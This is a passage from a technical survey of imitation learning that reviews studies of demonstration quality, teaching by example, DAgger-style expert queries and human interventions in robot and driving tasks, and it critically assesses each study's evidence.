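Luo and colleagues compared three ways of wiping a whiteboard with an eraser: directly by hand, with their device, and by teleoperation without force feedback. The forces recorded with the device resembled those of the bare hand, while those from teleoperation were unsteady. They analysed only one representative run of each kind, so the comparison can't show how often the difference occurs.

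They also trained policies on the device's recordings, with and without the force or touch readings as input. The policy lifted a full water bottle in every trial when it received grip-force readings and in none when it didn't. When the task was to drop the inner of two nested cups and keep hold of the outer one, touch readings raised success from 20 to 100 per cent. The readings are therefore useful to a policy, but the tests don't show that the device yields better training data than teleoperation, because no policy learned from teleoperated runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated how much the more natural handling contributes.

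### Written demonstrations

People demonstrate for a language model by writing the answer it should give. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT in 2022, contractors wrote answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to predict them, which is behaviour cloning. The comparisons used to fit a reward model came afterwards. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had been trained in a similar order. Its policy began by cloning human moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, as Mu and Su (2023) recount in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*.

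A written demonstration doesn't show most of the work behind it. A contractor may spend twenty minutes checking a date in an encyclopaedia and then write one confident sentence. The model is trained only on the sentence, so it may learn to state dates confidently whether or not it has reliable information about them. It is also unclear which answers the contractor could have given (the choice set). The contractor may have written a short answer because they think short answers are best, or because their shift was about to end. If the contractor was following a style guide, the answer is partly evidence of what the guide's authors wanted, as with the raters of Atari clips.

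### Showing a task and doing it

People often behave differently when they know a learner is watching. In a discussion of demonstration as communication, Ho, Cushman and colleagues point to pauses, repetitions and exaggerations, which take on a special meaning when both sides understand that the performer wants to convey something. For example, a courier showing a trainee the way might stop at a gate, ride back and go through it again, which a courier who was only delivering a parcel would not do.

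In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people who were deliberately teaching a task with people who were simply performing it. They developed a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration, and in two experiments participants changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from the people who were teaching, even though these algorithms don't assume that the demonstrator is teaching.

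The courier's three routes show how this can happen. Route A is short but crosses the lawn, B is longer, and C is longer still. Suppose the courier dislikes crossing the lawn and β is 1, as before. When she is just working, she chooses according to the reward-rational model. When she is teaching, suppose she imagines a learner that starts with even odds and knows only that model. She then chooses each route in proportion to the probability that the learner would give to her true reward after seeing that route.

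| Route | Learner's probability for her true reward | How often she takes it when working | How often she takes it when teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 24% | 11% |
| B | 0.85 | 67% | 44% |
| C | 0.85 | 9% | 44% |

Teaching halves the number of misleading trips across the lawn. On average, the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward rises from 0.70 to 0.78, even though the learner doesn't know that the demonstrations are meant to teach. However, this teacher rides the needlessly long route C as often as B, because both are equally good evidence and the model doesn't account for her effort. A more sensible teacher would weigh how much a route teaches against the effort of riding it.

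### Why the best lesson can be a poor performance

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced CIRL, a game for a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players try to maximise the same total reward. That total includes the reward the robot gets after the lesson, so the person has a reason to teach.

Suppose a courier earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for each kilometre she travels. The north locker is 2 kilometres away, and the south locker is 8 kilometres further along the same road. She does best by delivering to the north locker, for a reward of 8. If she then continues to the south locker to show the robot that this locker also works, her reward for the day falls to zero.

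The robot will make ten deliveries on its own, and five of them start a kilometre beyond the south locker. If it has learned only about the north locker, it travels 9 kilometres and earns 1 on each of those five. If it has learned about both, it earns 9 on each. The detour lowers the reward by 8 during the demonstration but adds 40 over the five later deliveries, so it is the courier's best choice, although anyone judging her as a courier would call it a mistake.

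Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot learning to navigate a space with two high-reward places. The instructive demonstration visits both, and the robot estimates the reward better from it than from an expert's demonstration.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test in which a simulated person and a robot prepared one of four recipes from three ingredients. The pair made the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time when the person taught as CIRL prescribes, even if the person sometimes chose badly. When the person acted as ordinary IRL assumes, the pair succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the person was perfectly rational and about 40 per cent if the person was prone to errors.

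The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to perform a task well than to teach it optimally, because optimal teaching also requires them to consider how the robot learns. Exact solutions are also hard to compute, and the survey treats CIRL mainly as a theoretical tool and a basis for more practical methods.

### What if the learner is wrong about the teaching?

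If people sometimes teach and sometimes don't, a robot's designers must decide which to assume. Milli and Dragan compare the two mistakes in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her objective, and *pedagogic* if she acts so as to teach it to a robot that takes her literally. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

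Suppose the courier visits only the north locker because it is the nearest. A literal robot learns that the north locker works and stays undecided about the south one. A pedagogic robot assumes the courier is teaching and would have gone on to the south locker if it worked, so it wrongly rules that locker out. If the courier is teaching and visits both lockers, the literal robot may be unable to explain the long ride, but it still learns that both work.

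Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. When both sides share the same payoff, a pedagogic robot with a literal person always does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The ordering follows from the definitions:

payoff(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal person, literal robot) ≥ payoff(literal person, pedagogic robot)

A pedagogic person chooses whatever works best with a literal robot, so replacing her with a literal person can't raise the payoff. A literal robot has the correct model of a literal person, so giving the robot a wrong model can't raise it either. (My courier-style shorthand allows ties, which occur when the two kinds of person behave identically.)

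The proof makes the literal assumption the safer default, but it concerns idealised people. Real teachers may exaggerate the wrong thing or forget to show the south locker, and a robot that treats every omission as deliberate is more vulnerable to these mistakes. Milli and Dragan therefore also used data from human teaching to test the effect of wrong assumptions.

### Slow demonstrations and staged mistakes

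Robot researchers have recently asked operators to teach more deliberately. Some studies measure the demonstrations, for example by counting errors or jerky movements. Others train a policy and count how often it succeeds, which is the more useful test, though the result also depends on the learning algorithm. The policies below either copy actions or learn with a reward that the researchers supplied, so none of these studies tests an inferred reward.

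Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, studied six tasks on a real two-armed robot, ranging from stacking bowls to opening a lock. For each task, they collected 100 *fluent* demonstrations, in which a skilled operator worked efficiently, and 100 *deliberate* ones. In the deliberate runs, the operator moved at a normal pace until the robot was close to contact, then slowed and made small corrections. Sometimes the operator approached slightly off-centre on purpose and recovered.

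Behaviour cloning usually gives every frame of a recording equal weight. If α is the share of frames in which the robot is aligning one part with another, the training loss is

loss = (1 − α) × average loss while travelling + α × average loss while aligning

In fluent demonstrations of fitting a cap on a pen, α was about 10 per cent, so nine-tenths of the training covered the easy movement through the air. In deliberate demonstrations, α was about 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues also tried replaying the critical frames of the fluent runs more often, to give them more weight without new recordings. The table gives success rates for policies trained on their own model, with 15 trials per task.

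| Training data | Two easy tasks | Two middling tasks | Two hard tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90.0% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Fluent, critical frames replayed | 90.0% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate | 93.3% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |

On the hard tasks, the policy succeeded once in 30 trials after fluent demonstrations and six times after deliberate ones. The success rate of another model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, rose from 10 to 36.7 per cent on the same tasks. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives overall success rates of 50.0 and 64.4 per cent, while the table gives 44.4 and 56.7 per cent for the same comparison.

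Liu and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to coverage. Replaying frames gave alignment about as much weight as it had in the deliberate runs, but it couldn't add positions that the fluent operator never visited. A robot that drifts off-centre needs examples of someone recovering from there. But the deliberate runs were also longer, so they contained more distinct frames. Slow demonstrations without staged mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

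Changing the model instead of the data can also reduce the need for slow teaching. Liu and colleagues trained their model to predict how the scene would change over the next moments, using the motion already in the recordings. This raised the overall success rate to 54.4 per cent with fluent data and 62.2 per cent with deliberate data.

The staged mistakes complicate reward learning. An operator who deliberately misses the slot doesn't want the pen cap to miss it. A learner that treats the run as an ordinary attempt will need a low β to explain the miss, or may conclude that missing is harmless. The operator knows where the staged mistake begins and ends, and labeling those points would prevent this.

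### Getting several people to teach the same way

When several people teach one robot, each may have a perfectly good method and the mixture may still be bad. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, give the example of picking up a nut: some people move across the table and then down, others down and then across. They started with a policy trained on one skilled operator's demonstrations and scored each step of a new demonstration for compatibility with it:

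compatibility = 1 − (squared difference between the person's action and the policy's) ÷ λ, but never below 0

With λ at 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores 0. The formula applies only in familiar states. Gandhi and colleagues trained five copies of the policy and counted a state as unfamiliar when the copies' actions differed widely. They gave any action in an unfamiliar state the maximum score of 1, because the policy had something to learn there.

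New demonstrators first watched five of the original runs. While they worked, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5 per cent of the steps in a run scored zero, the program rejected the run and displayed the three worst stretches next to a similar original. The table gives the success rates of the policies after retraining.

| Task | Original policy | After unguided demonstrations | After guided demonstrations |
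|---|---|---|---|
| Put a round nut on a peg (simulated, 16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated, 4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Slide a fried egg onto a plate (real robot, 4 people) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

Unguided demonstrations made every policy worse. In the egg task, where people moved the arm by hand, some tilted the pan sideways, although the original operator had tilted it forwards. A resulting policy moved sideways and forwards before failing. The gain from guidance is less certain than it appears in the table. In the hammer and egg tasks, the same people gave their unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The nut task used separate groups, and the difference there was only six points.

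Guidance of this kind treats the first operator's way as the right one. Gandhi and colleagues mention people who disagree about whether milk or cereal goes into the bowl first. Their program would steer everyone towards the first operator's order. That makes it easier to clone a policy, but it removes the evidence a reward learner would need to detect the disagreement.

### Guidance from the robot and feedback after each run

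A robot can also guide its teacher by choosing where the next demonstration starts. Hou and Eiben divided 26 people into two groups. For one group, the robot began with a cube near its destination and gradually moved the starting point further away to make the task harder. For the other group, an earlier method called EARLY chose starting points where the robot's predictions of future reward were least reliable. Each person gave ten demonstrations before the guidance, ten during it and ten after, then ten more on a new task with an extra obstacle.

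During the guided phase, the gradual method took less of people's time and led to fewer failed attempts, with a median of 5 versus 11. Both groups reported a similar workload. Eight of the 13 people in the gradual group noticed that the robot was progressing from easy to hard, and seven said they later taught that way. In the EARLY group, only one person recognised that the robot requested help where its confidence was low.

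Policies trained on demonstrations given after the guidance had a median success rate of 90 per cent in the gradual group and zero in the EARLY group. But Hou and Eiben trained each group's policies with that group's own algorithm, so the difference reflects the algorithms as well as the teaching. The improvement from before the guidance to after it is a fairer measure of what people learned, and its median was 15 percentage points in the gradual group and zero in the EARLY group. This improvement can't be credited entirely to the guidance, because no group practised without it.

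Narayanan and colleagues gave operators written feedback after each run, without changing how starting points were chosen. In their system, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, tracks progress on the task. Other software checks the robot's readings for jerky movement, stalling, a gripper that repeatedly opens and closes, and commands near their limits. A language model then generates the feedback, which covers what went wrong, when it happened, and what to change.

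In a test on 100 recorded runs, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly rejected 2 of the 72 successes. It took 43 seconds to assess a run, but if it started during the run, it finished about 20 seconds after the run ended. An expert needed 15 seconds.

Three novices then tried the system. On the handover task, the operator who received feedback succeeded in 87 per cent of 30 runs, while the two without it succeeded in 67 and 53 per cent. Only one person received feedback on this task, so the difference could easily be due to talent. The system that gave the feedback also produced the quality scores and error counts, so an operator could improve on those measures by learning what the system penalises. Narayanan and colleagues did not train a policy on the demonstrations but list this as future work.

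That test matters because the system's quality criteria conflict with the results on slow teaching. Narayanan and colleagues count repeated corrections and stalling as faults, using thresholds calibrated on expert runs. But Liu and colleagues collected deliberate demonstrations with extra corrections and slow movement near contact, and the policies trained on them did better. Following the feedback might therefore keep an operator from dropping objects, but also from showing the robot how to recover.

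## When is it worth asking the expert during training?

An operator who stages mistakes has to guess which ones the robot will make. Running the robot's own policy removes this guesswork, because a person supplies the right action in the states the robot reaches. But that person has to watch an unfinished policy act and answer questions about situations a competent person would never get into. Nearly all the evidence on whether this is worthwhile concerns policies that copy actions. Queries chosen to identify a reward raise different problems, which the next section covers.

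### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a car learns to drive by copying a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane, and it earns a reward of 1 for every second it stays in the lane. Each second, it has a 0.001 probability of making a serious steering mistake that puts it on the verge. The driver never went there, so the car has no examples to copy and never gets back. The car loses an average of 4.9 units of reward on a 100-second drive and 18.8 on a 200-second drive, nearly four times as much. The longer drive has twice as many opportunities for a mistake, and each mistake loses about twice as many seconds of reward on average.

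Compounding error usually builds up gradually. A car trained on recorded driving drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, so the camera image looks slightly unlike the recordings. The next steering angle is then slightly worse, and the car drifts further.

The experienced driver could have brought the car back from the verge in three seconds, so the mistake would have added only 3 to the loss if the driver had then taken over. The recoverability μ is the largest such loss over every state and every wrong action. If the cloned policy had also learned to return in three seconds, its average loss would be about 0.3 on the short drive and 0.6 on the long one, growing in proportion to the length of the drive. Mistakes in this task are easy to correct, but the recordings contain no examples of recovery.

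### DAgger's loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that collects the missing examples. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes its loop, which for the car would work as follows:

1. The expert and the current policy share the driving. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability w, and otherwise the policy does. If w starts at 1, the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations.
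2. The expert labels every state on the drive with the action they would take there, including the states that the policy got the car into.
3. Engineers add these labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. They train a new policy on the whole collection and start again, normally with a smaller w.

In the second round, the car may wander onto the verge. The expert might label that state "steer gently left", even though the car carries on into the grass. The next policy then has an example of how to return, but it may return too sharply and cross the centre line. The expert's labels from the following round cover that mistake.

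Because the data is pooled, each new policy has to do well on every drive so far. Ross and colleagues' guarantee relies on this. They treat each round as a prediction problem and require a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Because the states in each round come increasingly from the learner's own driving, such an algorithm must, under some further assumptions, find a policy that performs well in the states that policy leads to. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

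### Does interaction save demonstrations?

For years, theory seemed to favour DAgger over cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reviews the older bounds and shows that cloning can do much better than they suggest. The bounds below, which omit constants, limit how far the learner's reward can fall below the expert's. H is the number of steps in the task, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of trajectories, and B is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among.

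| Method and analysis | Bound on the lost reward | If each step can earn up to 1, so R = H |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | R × H × log B ÷ n | H² × log B ÷ n |
| DAgger | μ × H × log B ÷ n | μ × H × log B ÷ n |
| Cloning with log loss, new analysis | R × log B ÷ n | H × log B ÷ n |

The older cloning bound grows with the square of the task's length H, as the car's losses did. DAgger's bound grows in proportion to H if μ stays small. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, μ can be as large as H, and DAgger's bound is also quadratic.

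The new result applies to cloning with the *log loss*, which at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The older analysis bounded the share of steps on which the policy errs, then multiplied by the length of the task. Foster and colleagues instead analyse the policy's behaviour over a whole trajectory. A simple case shows why this removes a factor of H. Suppose that the expert and all the candidate policies always act the same way in the same state, and that one candidate would depart from the expert somewhere on 10 per cent of drives. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 50 recorded drives is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The recordings will therefore almost certainly rule it out, whether each drive lasts a minute or an hour. Any candidate that remains departs from the expert on few drives, and loses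 at most R in reward on each of them.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general, even in benign tasks, when efficiency is measured by the number of trajectories. The result holds even though the interactive learner gets an expert label for every state in each trajectory.

This result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and that each policy uses the same parameters at every step, as an ordinary neural network does. If the car had a separate rule for each second, the cloning bound would regain its factor of H, and interaction could help again. The linear growth in the last column also requires a deterministic expert. If the expert varies their actions at random, the loss from cloning can still grow with the square of the length, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

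The first assumption is hard to satisfy with human experts. For example, no policy that sees only camera images can match a driver who brakes on hearing a siren. Foster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using artificial agents as experts. When they lengthened the task while rescaling the reward, on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the clone's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly. They acknowledge that cloning is probably unstable in some real applications and that interaction probably helps there, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

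### Counting answers one at a time

A person who labels a whole drive spends most of the time on states that the policy already handles well. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore measure cost by the number of labelled states instead of the number of trajectories. Their algorithm, STAGGER, lets the current policy complete a run, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next run. With N queries, the bound on the lost reward is

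μ × H × log B ÷ N

An answer given on request usually costs more than one more step of an ordinary demonstration, since the person has to stop and work out what is going on. Li and Zhang call the ratio of these costs C. The money for N queries would therefore pay for C × N recorded steps, or C × N ÷ H complete demonstrations. Putting that number of demonstrations into Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning gives

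R × H × log B ÷ (C × N)

The query bound is lower when C is less than R ÷ μ, and much lower when C is far below that value. Queries are therefore attractive when answers are fairly cheap and mistakes are easy to correct.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and a laboratory has a budget of 10,000 recorded steps. This is enough for ten demonstrations, so the bound for cloning is 1,000 × log B ÷ 10, or 100 log B. The table compares this with using the same budget for queries.

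| Cost ratio C | Recoverability μ | Queries the budget buys | Bound for cloning | Bound for queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3,333 | 100 log B | 3 log B |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 log B | 100 log B |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,333 | 100 log B | 300 log B |

In the first row, the bound for queries is about 33 times lower than for demonstrations. In the second, each answer takes as much effort as 100 recorded steps, and the two methods are equal. In the third, one wrong action can lose the entire reward. Seeing where the learner goes wrong is then less useful than watching the expert for longer, so demonstrations work better even though answers take little effort.

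These figures compare upper bounds and ignore constants, so they give an idea of which tasks suit queries but don't predict how well either policy would perform. With 22,000 candidate policies, log B is about 10 and the bound for cloning is 1,000. That is all the available reward, so the bound is uninformative. A neural network can represent far more than 22,000 policies.

This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which measures expert feedback in whole trajectories. If an expert must label all 1,000 states in a run before the policy changes, many of the labels concern the same mistake. STAGGER can correct that mistake after one label and use the next run to look for another mistake.

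Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained networks as the experts. STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to approach the expert's performance, although it gained less on easier tasks such as Ant and Hopper. On several tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Because these experts answer instantly and never tire, the experiment can't measure what C would be for a person.

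Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, combines both kinds of data. It discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a set of ordinary demonstrations, then uses expert queries to choose among the rest. They prove that it does not do much worse than using either kind of data alone, and they construct a task in which it does considerably better than both. The demonstrations help most clearly at the start of training. In a driving task, an untrained policy leaves the road at the first bend, so without demonstrations every early query would be about the same off-road situation.

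### Questions that are hard to answer

The theory assumes that the expert can give the right action for any state. This is hard for a person looking at a single frame of a car at an angle on a grass verge, because the right steering angle depends on the car's speed and the tyres' grip, which the picture doesn't show. Even with those numbers, most drivers couldn't name the angle, because they steer by turning the wheel a little, noticing how the car responds, and adjusting. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about robots in general: when a robot strays far from the states a person would visit, that person finds it hard to say what the robot should do without directly interacting with the environment.

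Many later versions of DAgger therefore replace the label with an intervention, in which the person takes over, drives for a while and hands control back. In the best-known version, HG-DAgger, the person also decides when to do so, and researchers call such methods *human-gated*. The person can steer back to the lane by feel, and the recording contains a whole recovery instead of isolated labels. Li and Zhang note that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately, but they leave that difference to future work, so a laboratory can't use their bounds to decide how many interventions to collect.

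### What corrections add in practice

*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent gains from corrections. People wearing a headset and holding grippers with sensors folded cardboard boxes and hung up jackets, and software translated their movements into movements for a two-armed wheeled robot. Policies trained on 393 box recordings and 261 jacket recordings scored an average of only 6.8 per cent on the real robot, on a scale that gives partial credit for each stage of the task.

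An operator then watched the robot try each task and corrected it through hand controllers. Liu and colleagues kept 60 successful corrected runs per task, retrained the policy from scratch on all the data, and repeated the process once. The score rose to 50.7 per cent after the first round and 79.8 per cent after the second. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the operator's next corrections dealt with failures that the previous policy had never reached.

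Some of this gain probably came from a change in the kind of data. The original recordings contain the positions of the grippers but not the forces. A robot presses on a cardboard tab by aiming for a point beyond it, and the recorded positions don't include that point. The corrected runs do, because they contain the robot's own commands, and this would be true whether or not the learner chose the states. A policy trained on the corrected runs alone scored 73.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the corrections with 120 ordinary demonstrations on the same robot, which would have separated the two effects. They point out that such demonstrations are often difficult to collect on tasks like these, and that the operator managed the corrections because the first policy already moved roughly in the right way.

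The parts of each run that the policy completed without the operator's help were also useful. When Liu and colleagues left them out and trained only on the original recordings and the operator's corrections, the score after two rounds was ten points lower, at 69.8 per cent.

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of choosing the right states. Karli and Fitzgerald used π0-FAST, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions, on ten simulated household tasks. A second program used the probabilities the model gave to its own actions to predict when it needed help. At those points, an expert demonstrated the rest of the task. For comparison, they collected the same number of demonstrations from the beginning of the same tasks. They gathered new data for the five tasks on which the model did worst and added them to the original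 training data.

| New demonstrations started from | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new demonstrations | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| The beginning of the task | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| The first uncertain state in each run | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Every uncertain state in each run | 68.4% | 48.4% | 88.4% |

Extra demonstrations from the beginning of the task barely raised success, while the same number from the first uncertain state raised it by 12 points. Asking again at every later uncertain state required more demonstrations and brought no detectable benefit. Success was 72.4 per cent when asking only at the first uncertain state and 68.4 per cent when asking at all of them, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.17), so it doesn't show that asking less often is better. A demonstration from the first uncertain state continues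 to the end of the task, so it may already cover what later ones would have shown.

The advantage depended on how the data were rescaled. Before training, engineers rescale a robot's readings and actions to a standard range. In the experiment above, Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated that range to include the new data. When they kept the original range, the success rates were 61.6 per cent with demonstrations from the first uncertain state and 60.6 per cent with demonstrations from the beginning. They also scored each retrained policy at its best point in training, which inflates the success rates in every row of the table except the first.

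Their results also show why DAgger keeps its old data. When they trained only on the new demonstrations from the first uncertain states, success fell to 28.4 per cent overall and to 0.4 per cent on the five tasks the demonstrations were meant to improve. The new demonstrations covered how to finish a task that had started to go wrong, but not the steps leading up to that point.

### Who decides when to hand over?

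A person who has to intervene at the right moment can't do much else. This may be acceptable with one robot, but it is a serious cost for a company with one supervisor and a warehouse full of robots. *Robot-gated* methods leave the person free until the robot asks for help. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of handovers × (time lost in switching + actions per intervention)

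If switching control takes as much time as 20 actions, two interventions of 10 actions each have a total burden of 60, while a single intervention of 20 actions has a burden of 40. So it can be better to ask less often and keep the person in control for longer.

Their method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when a state is novel or risky. Like Gandhi and colleagues' program, it measures novelty by how much the outputs of several copies of the policy differ. It measures risk by estimating the chance that the robot will fail to reach the goal. Some states are familiar but still risky. When the robot lowers a ring onto a peg, for example, every run passes through the same place, and a small error there spoils the task. The supervisor specifies how often they are willing to be interrupted, and the program sets its thresholds to match.

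In a 2021 study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously instead.

| Method | When the person took over | Interventions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | When the person chose to | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
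| SafeDAgger | When the robot expected to act differently from the person | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | As for SafeDAgger, but for longer at a time | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | When the state was novel or risky | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who gave the robots their full attention completed barely half as many tasks as people who played cards and waited for ThriftyDAgger to interrupt them, and they reported more frustration and mental effort. Hoque and colleagues suspect that watching three robots at once was too hard. Participants completed the fewest tasks with SafeDAgger, so a robot that asks for help too often can be worse than one that never asks.

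The study measured how much the robots achieved under supervision, not what they learned. In a separate test with a single robot, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for cloning, which had received extra demonstrations to make up for its lack of interventions. But ThriftyDAgger used an average of 44 human actions in each successful training run and HG-DAgger only 20, so the better policy also had more human data to learn from.

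Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, change what happens after the person takes hold of the controls. In HG-DAgger, the policy then has no influence. BlenDAgger combines the two:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

The weight α falls when the person and the policy disagree, when the policy is in an unfamiliar state, and when the person pushes hard. Two of the researchers collected corrections for a real robot arm over five rounds. With blended control, the final policy put a can away in a cupboard in 70 per cent of trials and scooped almonds into a bag in 50 per cent, compared with 40 and 15 per cent with HG-DAgger. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

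Fourteen novices then tried both methods. With blending, they finished successful runs faster and spent less time intervening. The evidence for the difference in speed is fairly strong, since the measurements were 13 times as probable if the methods differed as if they did not. The result for workload was inconclusive, so blending may not have made the job feel any easier. Policies also improved less with novices' corrections than with the researchers'. On the almond task, the novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced the success rate to zero. How much an intervention helps depends on the skill of the person making it, and published results usually come from skilled operators, often the researchers themselves.

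Blending complicates reward learning because the executed action is no longer the person's choice. The average α was 0.57 for the novices, so on average more than half of a correction came from the policy. If a learner treats the blended movement as evidence about the person, it will partly infer that the person wants whatever the policy was already doing. Engineers can avoid this by recording the person's input separately. However, the blended action seems to be the better target for copying. In a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues executed the blend but trained on the human part alone, and success after three rounds was 23 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when they trained on the blend.

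### What the timing of an intervention reveals

Most of these methods learn from what the person does after taking over. The decision to take over, or to sit still, is also evidence about what the person wants. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model it as a comparison between the person's own action and the one they expect from the robot:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

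The value of an action is the total reward that follows from it. The effort of intervening is c, and Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(2) is 0.98 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot is about to do, because a moving robot can't ask for approval before every action.

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car sees that it is about to pass close to a cyclist. The passenger could take the wheel and leave more room. The learner starts by treating two possibilities as equally likely. Either the passenger doesn't mind how close the car passes, so both actions have the same value, or the passenger does mind, and leaving more room is worth 3 more. If c is 1, a passenger who doesn't mind intervenes with probability 0.16, and one who minds intervenes with probability 0.98. The table shows the probability the learner should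 then assign to the passenger minding.

| Effort of intervening, c | After an intervention | After no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 4 | More than 0.99 | 0.46 |

A passenger's inaction is strong evidence that they don't mind the driving if taking the wheel is easy, but almost none if it is hard. An intervention when it is hard is close to proof that they object. A learner that assumes c is 1 when it is really 4 will conclude from a tired passenger's inaction that close passes are fine.

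The passenger's expectations matter just as much. Suppose the passenger wrongly believes that the car is about to move out and give the cyclist room. The passenger then has no reason to intervene under either possibility, so the learner should stay at even odds. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method therefore trains a second network to model what the person thinks the robot will do. They list as a limitation the assumption that people have an accurate picture of the robot, and note that their model considers only the current moment, whereas a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over.

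MILE uses this model to train a policy, not to recover a reward. It assumes that the person chooses actions by the exponential rule from the first section, with β fixed at 1. The difference between two actions' values then equals the difference between their log probabilities, so the policy network can supply the values that the intervention model needs. When the person does not intervene, training makes that inaction more probable under the model, which gives the policy some information even where there are no demonstrations.

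On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other intervention methods improved little. The initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. MILE also did well in simulation, but there a program decided when to intervene, using the same model that MILE assumes.

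A study with ten people provides a better test of the model. Participants intervened in about 30 to 40 per cent of time steps, and the model predicted when they would intervene better than an ordinary neural network trained on their earlier interventions. This suggests people weigh something like the expected damage against the effort. The result doesn't establish the value of c, which Korkmaz and Bıyık set separately for each task.

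### Letting an unfinished policy act

All these methods require the policy to act before it is good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot that breaks dishes while learning to load a dishwasher. In DAgger's original loop, the expert's label doesn't prevent this, because the robot carries out the policy's action and only records the label. An intervention can prevent damage, but only if the person notices in time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in the second a passenger might take to react.

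Asking for help before acting can make a robot safer only if it recognises the danger, which it learned to do from limited data. Hoque and colleagues trust their risk estimate only in states similar to those in the data, which is one reason they also check for novelty. Karli and Fitzgerald warn that their program for predicting when the robot needs help can miss some of those states. They worked in simulation, where nothing breaks and they could reset the scene to any uncertain state, whereas a laboratory can't put a real car back into a skid to ask what the driver would have done.

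The recoverability condition is helpful here too. Where a single wrong action can be disastrous, μ is close to R, so queries lose their statistical advantage over demonstrations in the situations where it is most dangerous to let the policy act. Where mistakes are easy to undo, safety and statistical efficiency both favour asking the expert. For example, a robot learning to fold boxes can act and query the expert because its mistakes only waste some cardboard. For driving on a mountain road, it makes more sense to start with ordinary demonstrations, have drivers show how to recover at low speed, and let the learner make its own mistakes only in a simulator.

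## Does learning a reward change which data are needed?

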